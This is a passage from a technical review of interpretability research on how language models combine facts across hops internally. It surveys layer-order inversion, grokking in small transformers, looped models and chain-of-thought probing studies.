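This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet. It also means that the best J-lens evidence for a separate bridge step still comes from Claude, even though the researchers who studied Gemma found a Texas step with other tools. Nanda's team could test the explanation by repeating the comparison on questions whose bridge and answer have little in common, such as an age and a chemical element. Computing time shouldn't be an obstacle, since the team also made a J-lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight graphics processors, using four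 text samples.

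## Longer chains and other tasks: do the steps come in order?

When Gurnee and colleagues edited Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations on two-hop questions, replacing the bridge took effect earlier in the model than replacing the answer. We would expect this if the model finishes the first hop before starting the second. Longer chains are a harder test because they have more steps that could come out of order. For example, "The official language of the country containing the birthplace of the performer of Imagine is" takes four hops, from the song to John Lennon, then Liverpool, the United Kingdom, and English.

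According to the sequential hypothesis, each hop has its own band of layers, later than the band for the hop before it. If ℓ(e) is the layer at which the model works out entity e, then three bridges and an answer should satisfy:

ℓ(e₁) < ℓ(e₂) < ℓ(e₃) < ℓ(e₄)

This is a stronger claim than that the answer depends on the bridges. A model could use Lennon to find Liverpool and still have "English" available from the start as a likely guess. Researchers also observe only the first layer at which some tool can read the entity, which may not be ℓ, the layer where the model computes it.

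### Four-hop answers that appear too early

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Xukai Liu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops and known bridges. They used questions that GPT-J or Llama 3 8B answered correctly and whose individual facts the model also knew. With Patchscopes, which has the model put a hidden state into words, they recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable, both at the end of the subject ("Imagine" in the example) and at the last token of the question.

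| Model | Hops | First bridge readable at the subject | Answer readable at the last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The two-hop averages are in the expected order. On four-hop questions, however, Llama 3's answer becomes readable more than a layer before the first bridge. At the last token, the order is completely reversed, with the three bridges first readable at average layers of 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1, and the answer at 4.2. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

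The answer comes before the first bridge in only one of the six rows, but these are averages, which can hide a lot of variation between questions. Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions for Llama 3, using those where both entities were readable. The answer came before the first bridge in 37% of 258 two-hop questions, even though the two-hop averages look orderly. The share rose to 46% of 185 three-hop questions and 70% of 116 four-hop questions.

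### Recall first, select later

Liu and colleagues explain these results by extending Geva and colleagues' account of how models recall single facts. In this recall-and-extract account, MLPs in the early layers recall many entities that fit the context, some more strongly than others. Attention in later layers then extracts the answer. Recall improves across layers and across tokens, as the model reads more of the question. By the last token, the model has read both "official language" and "Imagine", so "English" may already be likely before the model has identified Liverpool.

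They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes, which simplifies to:

P(answer) ≈ w_chain × p₁p₂…p_n + w_direct × p_direct + other routes

The weights w are the probabilities that the model takes each route. Each p in the first term is the chance of getting one hop right, given the hop before it, and p_direct is the chance of recalling the answer without the chain. If each hop succeeds 90% of the time, a two-hop chain succeeds 81% of the time and a four-hop chain 66%. The direct route doesn't involve this multiplication, so it could matter more in longer chains.

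Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues (2024) that models could still answer some multi-hop questions after losing the first-hop fact. A direct route would also explain this result, which is hard to explain if the steps happen in strict sequence.

To test whether the early recall affects the answer, Liu and colleagues used three runs:

1. Run the original question and record the probability of the correct answer.
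2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for the subject, and save the resulting activations.
3. Run the original question once more, replace one activation with its noisy counterpart, and measure how far the probability falls.

In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations near the end of the question had a larger effect than replacing them at the subject, and this effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, activations near the end mattered much less than those at the subject. Replacing the output of late attention layers at the last token also had a clear effect, as the account predicts.

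The noise enters only at the subject, so it can reach the end of the question only through attention. The GPT-J result therefore suggests that information about the subject arrives there early, but not that it includes the answer. The results from the two models are also hard to reconcile. Llama 3 has the clearest inversion, but early activations near the end of its questions have little effect. In GPT-J, these activations have a large effect, but on average the answer doesn't appear before the first bridge. Liu and colleagues describe the early recall as an "intuition-like" signal and acknowledge that this interpretation is a hypothesis.

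### Shortcuts, guesses and noise

Some of the early answers probably come from shortcuts. Based on the published counts, when Llama 3 could recall each of the individual facts, it answered 59% of two-hop questions, 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions correctly. If the model had to complete every hop, the fourth should have lowered its accuracy. GPT-J's accuracy did keep falling, from 44% to 27% to 19%.

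Greenblatt's results are another reason for suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model than Llama 3, scored at or near chance on his four-hop questions. His questions were different, but Llama 3 is unlikely to be better at genuine four-hop reasoning. Models can probably answer many of the MQuAKE questions without completing every hop. In the "Imagine" example, a model could guess English because the song title is in English and English is a common answer.

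If the model is using a shortcut, the inversion may be real, but it is weak evidence about the order of reasoning steps, because the model may not have taken those steps.

Patchscopes could also make answers seem to appear earlier than they do. Liu and colleagues note that its descriptions of early-layer states are often noisy and may mention common places by chance. They ran the procedure three times per question and recorded the earliest layer at which an entity appeared, so a single chance match could determine the result. If each description had a 3% chance of naming the answer by luck, fifteen independent descriptions (three runs at each of five layers) would have a 37% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.97¹⁵). A common answer such as "English" would be more likely to match by chance than an uncommon bridge such as "Liverpool".

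To reduce the noise, they discarded the 90% of descriptions that were least similar to the question. Llama 3's lead for the four-hop answer shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they applied this cutoff across the whole dataset, and was 0.8 layers when they applied it to each question separately. The dataset-wide cutoff also moved the layer at which the four-hop answer became readable at the subject from 4.6 to 10.3. A difference of one layer isn't very convincing when filtering can shift a measurement by more than five.

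The filters may also keep some chance matches, since a random mention of a language would resemble a question about languages. Looking for each question's answer in the hidden states of unrelated questions would be a better check, because it would show how early the answer appears by chance. Liu and colleagues report no such baseline.

The timing is also suspicious. Biran and colleagues found that on two-hop questions, important information moved to the final token at about layer 10 in Llama 3 8B. An answer readable at layer 4 would have to come from an earlier or weaker flow of information, or from a guess based on the wording. Patchscopes itself could also produce such a guess.

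Noise alone probably doesn't explain this. If both readouts were pure noise and the two entities were equally common, the answer would come first about half the time, but with four hops it comes first 70% of the time. However, answers may be more common words than first bridges, so without a baseline it is unclear how much of the 70% reflects the model's computation.

### Several candidates at once

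Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found that models seem to carry several candidate bridges forward, whereas the sequential hypothesis also suggests that a model settles on one before moving on. They applied the logit lens to four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 6,547 of Press and colleagues' questions about celebrities. Each question asks for a fact about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its capital or calling code. In the middle layers, several countries scored highly at once.

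For each type of question, they tried to predict the model's final scores from these middle-layer scores:

a₂ ≈ Q a₁

Here a₁ lists the scores for 117 countries at a middle layer, and a₂ lists the final scores for the possible answers. Q is a fitted matrix that depends on the type of question but not on the celebrity. If the model gives Italy a high score and Spain a lower one, Q might predict a high final score for Rome and a lower one for Madrid.

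From about two-thirds of the way through the models onward, this formula explained, on average, more than half of the variation in final scores for questions it hadn't been fitted to. For the first digit of calling codes in Llama 2 13B, it explained 86%. The middle-layer scores for countries also predicted the final answers better, on average, than the middle-layer scores for the answers did.

These results are compatible with ordered steps, because the scores for countries rise first, then fall as the scores for answers increase. But the second hop seems to work on a weighted list of countries instead of just one.

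However, Shalev and colleagues didn't intervene on the models, so the two sets of scores might have a common cause. An Italian-sounding name could promote both "Italy" and "Rome" without the model deriving one from the other. The researchers argue that independent associations would be unlikely to put many countries and their matching answers in the same order. That is a fair point, but a name that sounds strongly Italian and slightly Spanish could rank "Italy" above "Spain" and, independently, "Rome" above "Madrid".

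They also tried 100 invented names. The matrices fitted to real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variation on average, and 61% for calling codes in Llama 2 13B. The model can't have memorised where an invented person was born, though it can still respond to how the name sounds. The calling codes are the best evidence for a second hop, since a name is less likely to directly suggest a digit than a capital city.

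### Arithmetic and paths through trees

Arithmetic leaves less room for associations of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. At the last token, the Jacobian lens showed none of these numbers in the first third of the model. All three then rose in the rankings together and separated at about 71% of the model's depth. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8% of the depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that activation patching confirmed this order.

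A simpler example gave a similar result. While copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to silently evaluate 3² − 2, and the lens showed "nine" before "seven".

The representations of 21, 42 and 49 overlap early on, so even here the steps don't have completely separate bands of layers. Llama 3's inversion also happened only 13% to 18% of the way through the model, and the lens would probably have missed an early guess by Opus at that depth.

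*Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), describes a study by Lin and colleagues of models doing arithmetic without writing out the steps. The models often treated operations as if their order didn't matter, and their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

The most complete evidence for ordered steps comes from a very small model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find the path from a tree's root to a goal at the end of one branch. Each tree had 16 nodes, and the model received the root, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections. It output the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

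To choose even the first step, the model has to know which branch leads to the goal. It finds out by working backwards:

1. The first layer copies each parent's label to the position of its child, and copies the goal to the last token.
2. The next layer finds the goal among the children and copies its parent to the last token.
3. Each later layer does the same for the node just found, climbing one level at a time.

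Working backwards makes sense because a node can have several children but only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of problem in a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps. That model, too, must trace the path from the goal back to the root and then reverse it.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the sequence with causal scrubbing. If layer 4 retrieves the node three levels above the goal, its attention output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. They swapped outputs this way for each attention head, and the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps, which is much stronger evidence than a readout.

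The model stops working in strict order on longer paths, because its five layers can climb only five levels. On these paths it also works backwards from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at other token positions, and combines them at the last token. It also has a fallback that checks whether the current node's children are dead ends. The last two layers no longer do the job they do on short paths. So even a model trained solely on this task takes the steps in order only when it has enough layers for them.

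Earlier work found some evidence of ordered reasoning in ordinary language models. According to Pan and colleagues, Hou and colleagues (2023) recovered tree-shaped reasoning steps from the attention patterns of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Lower layers tended to select the relevant statements, and higher layers tended to carry out the reasoning. This evidence comes from probes, so Brinkmann and colleagues' replacement experiments are more convincing.

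### When the model writes its steps down

A model could work out the answer before writing its chain of thought, then write an explanation to match. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, checked for this in nine open models, using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained linear probes to read the value of each variable from the hidden state at every token and layer, and tested the probes on calculations that hadn't appeared in training.

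Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, the best probe identified B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9% of the time. Both figures reached 100% during the chain of thought. The probe could reliably identify B just before the model wrote its value, and A later, just before the final answer. The other models followed the same pattern, though accuracy for B before writing began ranged from 29% to 67%. The models may therefore have partly computed B while reading the problem, but they had not yet computed A.

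Kudo and colleagues then replaced blocks of hidden states with those from another problem. Replacing them in the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, but replacing them in the original question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent place where the model had written the information it needed. For example, when the model substituted 5 for B, it relied on the "B = 5" it had just written and didn't seem to recalculate 2 + 3.

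The steps here are ordered across tokens instead of layers, so this isn't direct evidence about latent reasoning. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B had to answer immediately, and it still got 77.8% of the problems right. The best probe accuracy for A before the answer began rose from 17.9% to 40.8%. This suggests that the model calculates more in advance when the examples in its prompt lead it to answer without writing out the steps. A model that computes its answer while writing may therefore be able to compute it earlier.

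Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect how the model reaches its answers, at least on these problems. They contrast this with a 2025 study by Cox, in which probes could sometimes predict the final answer from the hidden state before the chain of thought began. This happened on tasks such as judging whether statements about sports were plausible, which a model might do from memory. On a logical deduction task, Cox's probes also predicted the answer poorly.

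### What carries over from two-hop questions

The steps come in the clearest order in tasks where a model gains little by guessing, and this may matter more than the number of hops. For example, the number 17 has no obvious association with 49, and shuffling the connections in a tree stops a model from relying on their position. But in chains of well-known facts, the song, singer, country and language are all associated with one another, so the answer can become likely before the model has completed the steps.

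Questions like Greenblatt's about Tesla's age and radon could help separate these two explanations. If inversion comes mainly from associations, it should be rare on longer questions built from similarly unrelated facts, even in models that answer them well, but if the early layers recall distant answers more generally, it should remain common. This test would need models newer than those Liu and colleagues studied and open enough for researchers to inspect.

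For now, it is reasonable to generalise from two-hop questions and say that models can compute an intermediate result and use it later in the same forward pass. Claude's arithmetic and Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model both support this. The claim that each hop has its own band of layers is much less secure. It holds for short paths in the tree model, but the layers where the numbers appear in Claude's arithmetic overlap, and noisy evidence from four-hop factual questions goes against it. A researcher looking for the second bridge in a longer chain shouldn't assume that it will appear between the first bridge and the answer.

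## How small transformers learn to combine facts

Disputes about multi-hop reasoning in pretrained models are often about what was in the training data. When Llama 3 correctly links a song to a language, researchers can rarely tell whether it combined several facts or had already seen the song and language linked in training. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. Because they know every fact and question the model has seen, they can rule out memorisation when it answers a new question correctly.

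They also control how each fact appears in training, which turns out to matter as much as whether the model knows the fact.

### A knowledge graph of six people

Suppose a model trains on six facts about invented people:

- Ana's boss is Ben.
- Dee's boss is Ben.
- Eli's boss is Ben.
- Ben's friend is Cal.
- Ben's doctor is Ana.
- Ben's neighbour is Fay.

It also trains on two two-hop questions with their answers: Ana's boss's friend is Cal, and Dee's boss's doctor is Ana. These questions use four of the six facts, which we can call practised facts. The facts about Eli's boss and Ben's neighbour appear only on their own, so they are isolated facts. (Papers usually call the two groups in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

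Researchers can then test the model on four kinds of new question:

| Test question | First fact | Second fact | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dee's boss's friend | Practised | Practised | Cal |
| Eli's boss's friend | Isolated | Practised | Cal |
| Dee's boss's neighbour | Practised | Isolated | Fay |
| Eli's boss's neighbour | Isolated | Isolated | Fay |

In most of these experiments, each name and each relation is a single token. The model reads three tokens, such as "Dee boss friend", and predicts the fourth. It can identify the bridge, Ben, at the token "boss", but it has to produce the answer at "friend".

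### Learning long after memorising

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on facts from a random graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts, for 40,000 in total. The model saw all of these facts in training, along with two-hop questions. The researchers kept 5% of the facts out of these questions and included about seven questions for each of the others.

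The model memorised its training data after about 14,000 steps, with over 99% accuracy. Until then, it answered at most 9.2% of new questions correctly, even when it had practised combining the facts involved. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. When the model had learned both facts only in isolation, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

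The speed of grokking depended on the number of two-hop questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, the model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished memorising the training data. Adding more entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not have this effect.

Wang and colleagues explain this by counting what the model has to store. If there are N practised facts and φ two-hop questions per fact, then:

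memorising everything: N + φN items

combining facts: at most 2N items

With N = 38,000 practised facts and a ratio φ of 7.2, memorising requires storing 311,600 items, while combining requires at most 2N, or 76,000. As φ rises, memorising requires more items, but the limit for combining stays the same. Training includes weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and so favours the less complex solution. The number of items is only a rough proxy for complexity, but if the explanation is right, stronger weight decay should also speed up grokking, and it did.

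### Why the model needs two copies

The figure of 2N comes from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in the trained model. They used the logit lens to read hidden states, and patching to measure how much each state affected the answer. By layer 5, the model has retrieved the first fact, and the bridge is available at the first relation's token. Layers 6 to 8 then combine the bridge with the second relation, which has stayed at its own token, to retrieve the second fact. For "Dee boss friend", the model would represent Ben at "boss" by layer 5, then use the remaining layers to find Cal.

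The bridge was already readable before grokking began, but changing it had little effect on the answer. Its influence grew as the model learned to answer new questions. During memorisation, then, the model represented the bridge but mostly didn't use it. Probes are hard to interpret in pretrained models because the same could be true there.

The circuit also explains the failure on isolated facts. To complete "Ben neighbour" with "Fay", the model only has to store the fact in its lower layers, and no training example requires the upper layers to store it too. Given "Eli boss neighbour", the model identifies Ben by layer 5, but the remaining layers don't contain the fact about his neighbour. Wang and colleagues checked that the bridge and the second relation were both in place at layer 5 on these questions. Biran and colleagues rely on a similar limit in their account of second hops that start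 too late in pretrained models.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of model to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, which provides a good test of this explanation. The model doesn't need one age to look up the other, so its lower layers can retrieve both in parallel and its upper layers can compare them. After long training, it succeeded even when both ages were isolated facts. These models can therefore generally use isolated facts, but they have trouble when they need one late in the computation.

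When Wang and colleagues gave the lower four layers and the upper four the same parameters, the model also learned to answer two-hop questions about isolated facts, though much more slowly than questions about practised ones.

### An isolated first fact is easier than an isolated second one

Wang and colleagues' two-hop tests used either two practised facts or two isolated ones. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added questions that combined one of each and found three stages of learning. The model first memorised its training data, then learned to answer new questions about practised facts. Much later, it learned to answer questions with an isolated first fact, such as "Eli boss friend". It never learned to answer questions with an isolated second fact, such as "Dee boss neighbour", although some training runs lasted up to three weeks.

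Ye and colleagues got the same result in a more targeted experiment. They chose some facts and removed every training question that used them second, but kept questions that used them first. The model then failed new questions that needed those facts second, while its other answers were unaffected. In the toy graph, training on a question that starts from Ben's friend wouldn't help the model answer one that ends with Ben's friend. The more often training questions used a fact second, the sooner the model learned to use it that way.

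A model trained only on two-hop questions still learned to answer new ones, but it took longer than a model that also trained on the single facts.

Ye and colleagues looked for the bridge by copying a hidden state from one two-hop question into another with a different second relation. They counted a success only if the model applied the new question's second relation to the old question's bridge, so carrying over the old question's answer would not count. Success was highest in the middle layers at the first relation's token and close to zero during memorisation.

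They also checked how often the logit lens could read the bridge at layer 5:

| How the model reached the bridge | Memorisation | Practised facts combine | Isolated first facts also combine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through a practised fact | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Through an isolated fact | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that readability doesn't explain when the model starts to reason. The first row supports this conclusion, because the bridge was readable 92% of the time when the model could hardly answer any new questions. The second row is more ambiguous, since readability rose from 81% to nearly 100% while the model learned to use isolated first facts. But the researchers could already recover 98.6% of these bridges in the middle stage when they let the model's later layers process the state before reading it.

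### Different contexts, one representation

What changed more clearly with accuracy was how similar the representations of one bridge were across contexts. For each bridge, Ye and colleagues averaged the layer-5 states that came from practised facts. They then calculated two scores:

cohesion = average cosine similarity between those states and their average

alignment = average cosine similarity between states from isolated facts and the same average

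In the toy graph, cohesion would measure whether "Ana boss" and "Dee boss" lead to similar representations of Ben, and alignment would measure whether "Eli boss" also leads to a similar one.

Cohesion rose as the model learned to combine practised facts. Alignment rose later, together with accuracy on isolated first facts. This helps explain the difference between the hops. Once "Eli boss" produces the usual representation of Ben, the upper layers can apply whatever they have learned about him. But if they have never learned who Ben's neighbour is, they can't complete the second hop, however Ben is represented.

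Alignment and accuracy rose together when 80% of the facts were practised, but both stayed low when the share was 50% or 30%. In a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model, cohesion rose well before accuracy on practised facts did. Similar representations therefore seem necessary but not sufficient, because the model also has to learn the second hop.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed the single practised facts from training but kept the two-hop questions that used them. If the model represented the bridge in a form it could put into words, it should have been able to complete the missing facts. It could complete some of them early in training, but this ability later declined while accuracy on two-hop questions kept rising. So a model can combine facts through a bridge that it can't name at that position. If the logit lens shows no bridge in a pretrained model, that is only weak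 evidence that the model took a shortcut.

### Swapping one representation of Ben for another

Similar vectors might still have different effects on the later layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, tests this directly in a model with almost the same design and training data. The model again failed whenever the second fact was isolated, even after 3.5 million steps. The logit lens also showed a transition at layer 5. By that layer, the bridge was clearly readable at the first relation's token. In later layers, the signal for the second relation faded at the final token and the answer replaced it.

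For the main test, the researchers replaced the layer-5 bridge state in a two-hop question with a state for the same bridge from another context. In "Ana boss friend", for example, they would replace the state at "boss" with the one from "Dee boss" or "Eli boss". If the model has one general representation of Ben, the answer should still be Cal.

These replacements rarely worked early in training. Replacements from practised facts began to work as the model learned to answer new questions about those facts. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later, as the model learned to use isolated first facts. Random noise in the same position lowered accuracy, so the model was using that state. The successful replacements are better evidence than cosine similarity, because they show that the two states are interchangeable for the upper layers.

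To see what the upper layers do with single facts, the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8. The model still completed most single facts correctly. When they blocked attention from the second relation to the first in the same layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. For single facts, the lower layers have already found the answer, and the upper layers mostly convert it into an output. More training on single facts therefore wouldn't teach the upper layers to look up facts.

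If the model failed because its upper layers lacked a copy of the second fact, teaching those layers the missing facts should solve the problem. The researchers fed layer 6 the hidden states for an entity and a relation, such as "Ben" and "neighbour", and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the answer. They did this for all the isolated facts but added no two-hop questions about them. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact improved substantially, which is the most direct evidence for this explanation.

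The researchers prefer a looped model, in which the upper and lower halves of the layers share parameters. The table shows its accuracy on the questions that ordinary models fail. The natural-language facts come from Wikidata.

| Looped model and data | Only the second fact isolated | Both facts isolated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 83% | 54% |
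| GPT-style, natural language | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, natural language | 74% | 62% |

Kohli and colleagues' looped models also learned to combine facts that were never combined in training. To help explain why, the August study compared the bridge's representation at layer 5 with the representation of the same entity at layer 1, when it appears as an input word. The two had almost no similarity in the ordinary model (a cosine similarity of −0.003) but were much more similar in the looped model (0.81). Looping seems to make the model use one format for an entity it has read and an entity it has worked out, so the same stored facts apply to both.

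### Presenting the facts differently

An ordinary transformer can also learn to use isolated facts if the training data presents them in the right way. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, added a second version of each individual fact, with a meaningless placeholder token in front. "Ben neighbour" also appears as "placeholder Ben neighbour", which moves the relation to the position it has at the end of a two-hop question. They added no two-hop questions about isolated facts.

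On a graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on questions made from two isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%. They then removed parts of the training data to see what was necessary:

- When only isolated facts had the placeholder version, the model failed on questions about them.
- When all practised facts but only some isolated facts had it, the model partly succeeded.
- Without any two-hop questions in training, the model couldn't answer new questions about practised facts either.

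Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects isolated facts to practised ones, for which the model has learned to do the second hop. The ablations fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't examine the trained model's hidden states. It isn't clear why the placeholder would lead the upper layers to store a fact, since the lower layers could still look up Fay from "Ben neighbour" one position further along.

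The small graph was also unusually dense, with all 20 relations applying to every entity. On a graph as large as Wang and colleagues', accuracy on isolated facts improved but hadn't reached 100% when training ended. Giving the placeholder version to only some isolated facts didn't help there. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to close the remaining gap in the full version, but they haven't tested this.

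### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, use an even simpler setup with no two-hop questions in training. They train a model on single facts and on examples that just repeat the bridge, such as "Ben" followed by "Ben".

The examples that repeat names are meant to fill a gap in the invented data. The model learns to output "Ben" after "Dee boss" and "Cal" after "Ben friend", but these two examples don't require it to connect Ben as an output with Ben as an input. Lin and colleagues tested this by copying the state from the end of "Dee boss" into the position of "Ben" in "Ben friend". Without the examples that repeat names, the model couldn't answer such questions correctly.

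With the repetition examples, models answered almost all the two-hop questions when the data had only one first relation. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations to nine. When they kept only some of the repetition examples, accuracy was close to the share they kept.

However, the models may have learned a shortcut. Lin and colleagues obtained similar results from a one-layer model that gives every input token equal weight. It scores a possible answer c like this:

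score(c) = W[a, c] + W[r₁, c] + W[r₂, c]

Here a is the head entity, r₁ and r₂ are the relations, and W is a learned table of how much each input token raises the score of each output. The formula has no term for the bridge, so to get from Dee to Cal, the model needs a high W[Dee, Cal], even though the two never appear together in training.

The repetition examples can produce this link indirectly. They lead Ben's row of the table to favour both "Ben" and "Cal". Dee's row already favours "Ben", because he is her boss. Gradient descent tends to find tables with a simple structure that several rows share, so Dee's row comes to favour "Cal" too. Lin and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions and for data with one relation at each hop, that this model answers the two-hop questions correctly when trained with the repetition examples and fails when trained without them.

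The formula also suggests why more relations make the task harder. W[a, c] is the same regardless of the first relation in the question, so the table is less reliable when one head entity leads to several different answers. Accuracy in a standard GPT-2 model fell at a similar rate, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that it uses much the same shortcut. This is suggestive, but accuracy can fall at similar rates in two models for different reasons.

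Increasing weight decay or starting from smaller parameters improved accuracy on the harder data. These changes also made the state after "Dee boss" more like the state for "Ben", as a real two-hop process would require. Venuto and Venuto tried the repetition examples on their own data, which had 20 relations at both hops, and accuracy on new two-hop questions stayed at zero. They describe this as an adaptation of the idea, not an exact replication.

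The identity bridge complicates the case for using invented facts. Full control of the training data rules out memorised answers, but a model may still answer correctly without using the bridge entity.

### The cost of learning each fact twice

Wang and colleagues' circuit implies that latent two-hop reasoning needs more stored information than reasoning with a chain of thought. Choosing one of 2,000 entities takes log₂(2,000), or about 11 bits, so a random graph of 40,000 facts contains about 440,000 bits. With a single copy of each fact, an ordinary transformer could combine two facts only if the first was stored in an earlier layer than the second. To combine any two facts in either order, it needs two copies of each, one for the first hop and one for the second, which takes about 880,000 bits. If every hop needs its own layers, a chain of n hops could require up to n copies of each fact.

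A chain of thought avoids this because the model writes "Ben" before it looks up his neighbour. It can then use the same copy of a fact for either hop, and 440,000 bits are enough for a chain of any length.

Storing a second copy of a fact may be less of a problem than training the model to learn it. A large model might have enough room, but its upper layers would still have to be trained on the fact. In these experiments, this required two-hop questions that use the fact as the second step, direct training of the upper layers, or possibly Venuto and Venuto's placeholder versions. A model that writes out its steps can learn the fact just once, as a standalone fact.

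Two-hop reasoning requires at most two copies of each fact. A fact that only ever comes first doesn't need a second copy, and a looped model doesn't need second copies at all.

### When the facts are in the prompt

A model doesn't need to store facts that the prompt supplies. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on prompts containing five separate two-hop chains in mixed order. In one chain, Ana might lead to Ben and Ben to Cal. If the prompt then ends with "Ana", the model has to answer "Cal". The names change roles in every prompt, so memorising them doesn't help.

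For about the first 400 steps, the model learned to guess among the five possible end points. It could exclude the bridges because each appears twice, once as the end of a link and once as the start of another, and the two appearances had opposite effects that cancelled out. At around 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. The model had learned to follow the chain:

1. In the first layer, each name at the end of a link copies the name at the start. Ben's position now also contains "Ana".
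2. In the second layer, the final "Ana" attends to the position that contains a matching "Ana", and copies "Ben" from it.
3. In the third layer, it uses "Ben" to search in the same way and finds "Cal".

Guo and colleagues could skip all the MLPs with almost no loss of accuracy. When a model answers from stored facts, by contrast, the MLPs do much of the recall. When the facts are in the prompt, attention finds them by matching names, so the model needs no separate copy of a fact for each hop. It must still do the steps in order, and this method takes one more layer than there are hops.

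Pretrained models don't always use such a method. Guo and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B could follow a single chain but guessed between the possible answers when the prompt contained a second, irrelevant chain. A small amount of further training fixed this.

Having the facts in the prompt can also be a disadvantage when there are thousands of them. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro a difficult version of their comparison task, in which the models had to find the relevant facts in a very long list. The best accuracy was 37.3%, against 33.3% for chance. A small transformer trained on the facts got 99.3%. The commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

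### Limits of the small models

The finding most likely to apply to large models is that an ordinary transformer can't use a fact in its upper layers if only the lower layers store it. This follows from the architecture, and using larger models or two-token names didn't change the overall pattern in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The transition point, layer 5, is much less likely to carry over, because these models have only eight layers and were trained on only a few kinds of short input.

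The strict division between practised and isolated facts is also artificial. Real text mentions the same fact in many ways, including after descriptions such as "her boss" or "the country's capital", so a pretrained model may have had some practice using it as the second step. That could help explain why the best models of 2024 did so much better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year. Ye and colleagues' finding about how often a fact appears as the second step fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation on the text those models learned from.

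The amount of training is another difference. Wang and colleagues' model needed about 50 times as long to combine facts as to memorise them, and developers normally repeat their training text far less than that. But raising the share of two-hop examples removed most of the delay. Ye and colleagues argue that real text contains more chains of facts than isolated facts. That is plausible, but they give no measurement, and they describe their results as only preliminary guidance for large language models.

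Invented graphs also lack the associations that help pretrained models guess. Their facts are random, so a model can't guess a neighbour's name from a boss's name. A pretrained model might therefore answer questions that these small models can't, even if it has the same difficulty with storage.

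## Why facts learned separately often fail to combine in pretrained models

Small transformers trained on invented graphs have trouble using a fact as the second step unless it was used that way in training. A pretrained model such as Llama 3 has been trained on an enormous amount of text, so it might have learned a way of combining facts that also works for new ones. Balesni and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning pretrained models (training them a little further on a small set of text) on invented facts. When the models learned two invented facts from separate documents, they couldn't combine them without writing out their reasoning. They did better when the two facts appeared together, or when one was a real fact they had already learned in pretraining.

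### Two invented facts in separate documents

The main experiment used 693 chains of two facts, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The names are mostly ordinary English words because each had to fit in a single token. For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without, to give the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts in training and were then tested on the two-hop questions. Each fact and each version of a question appeared in 30 phrasings, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

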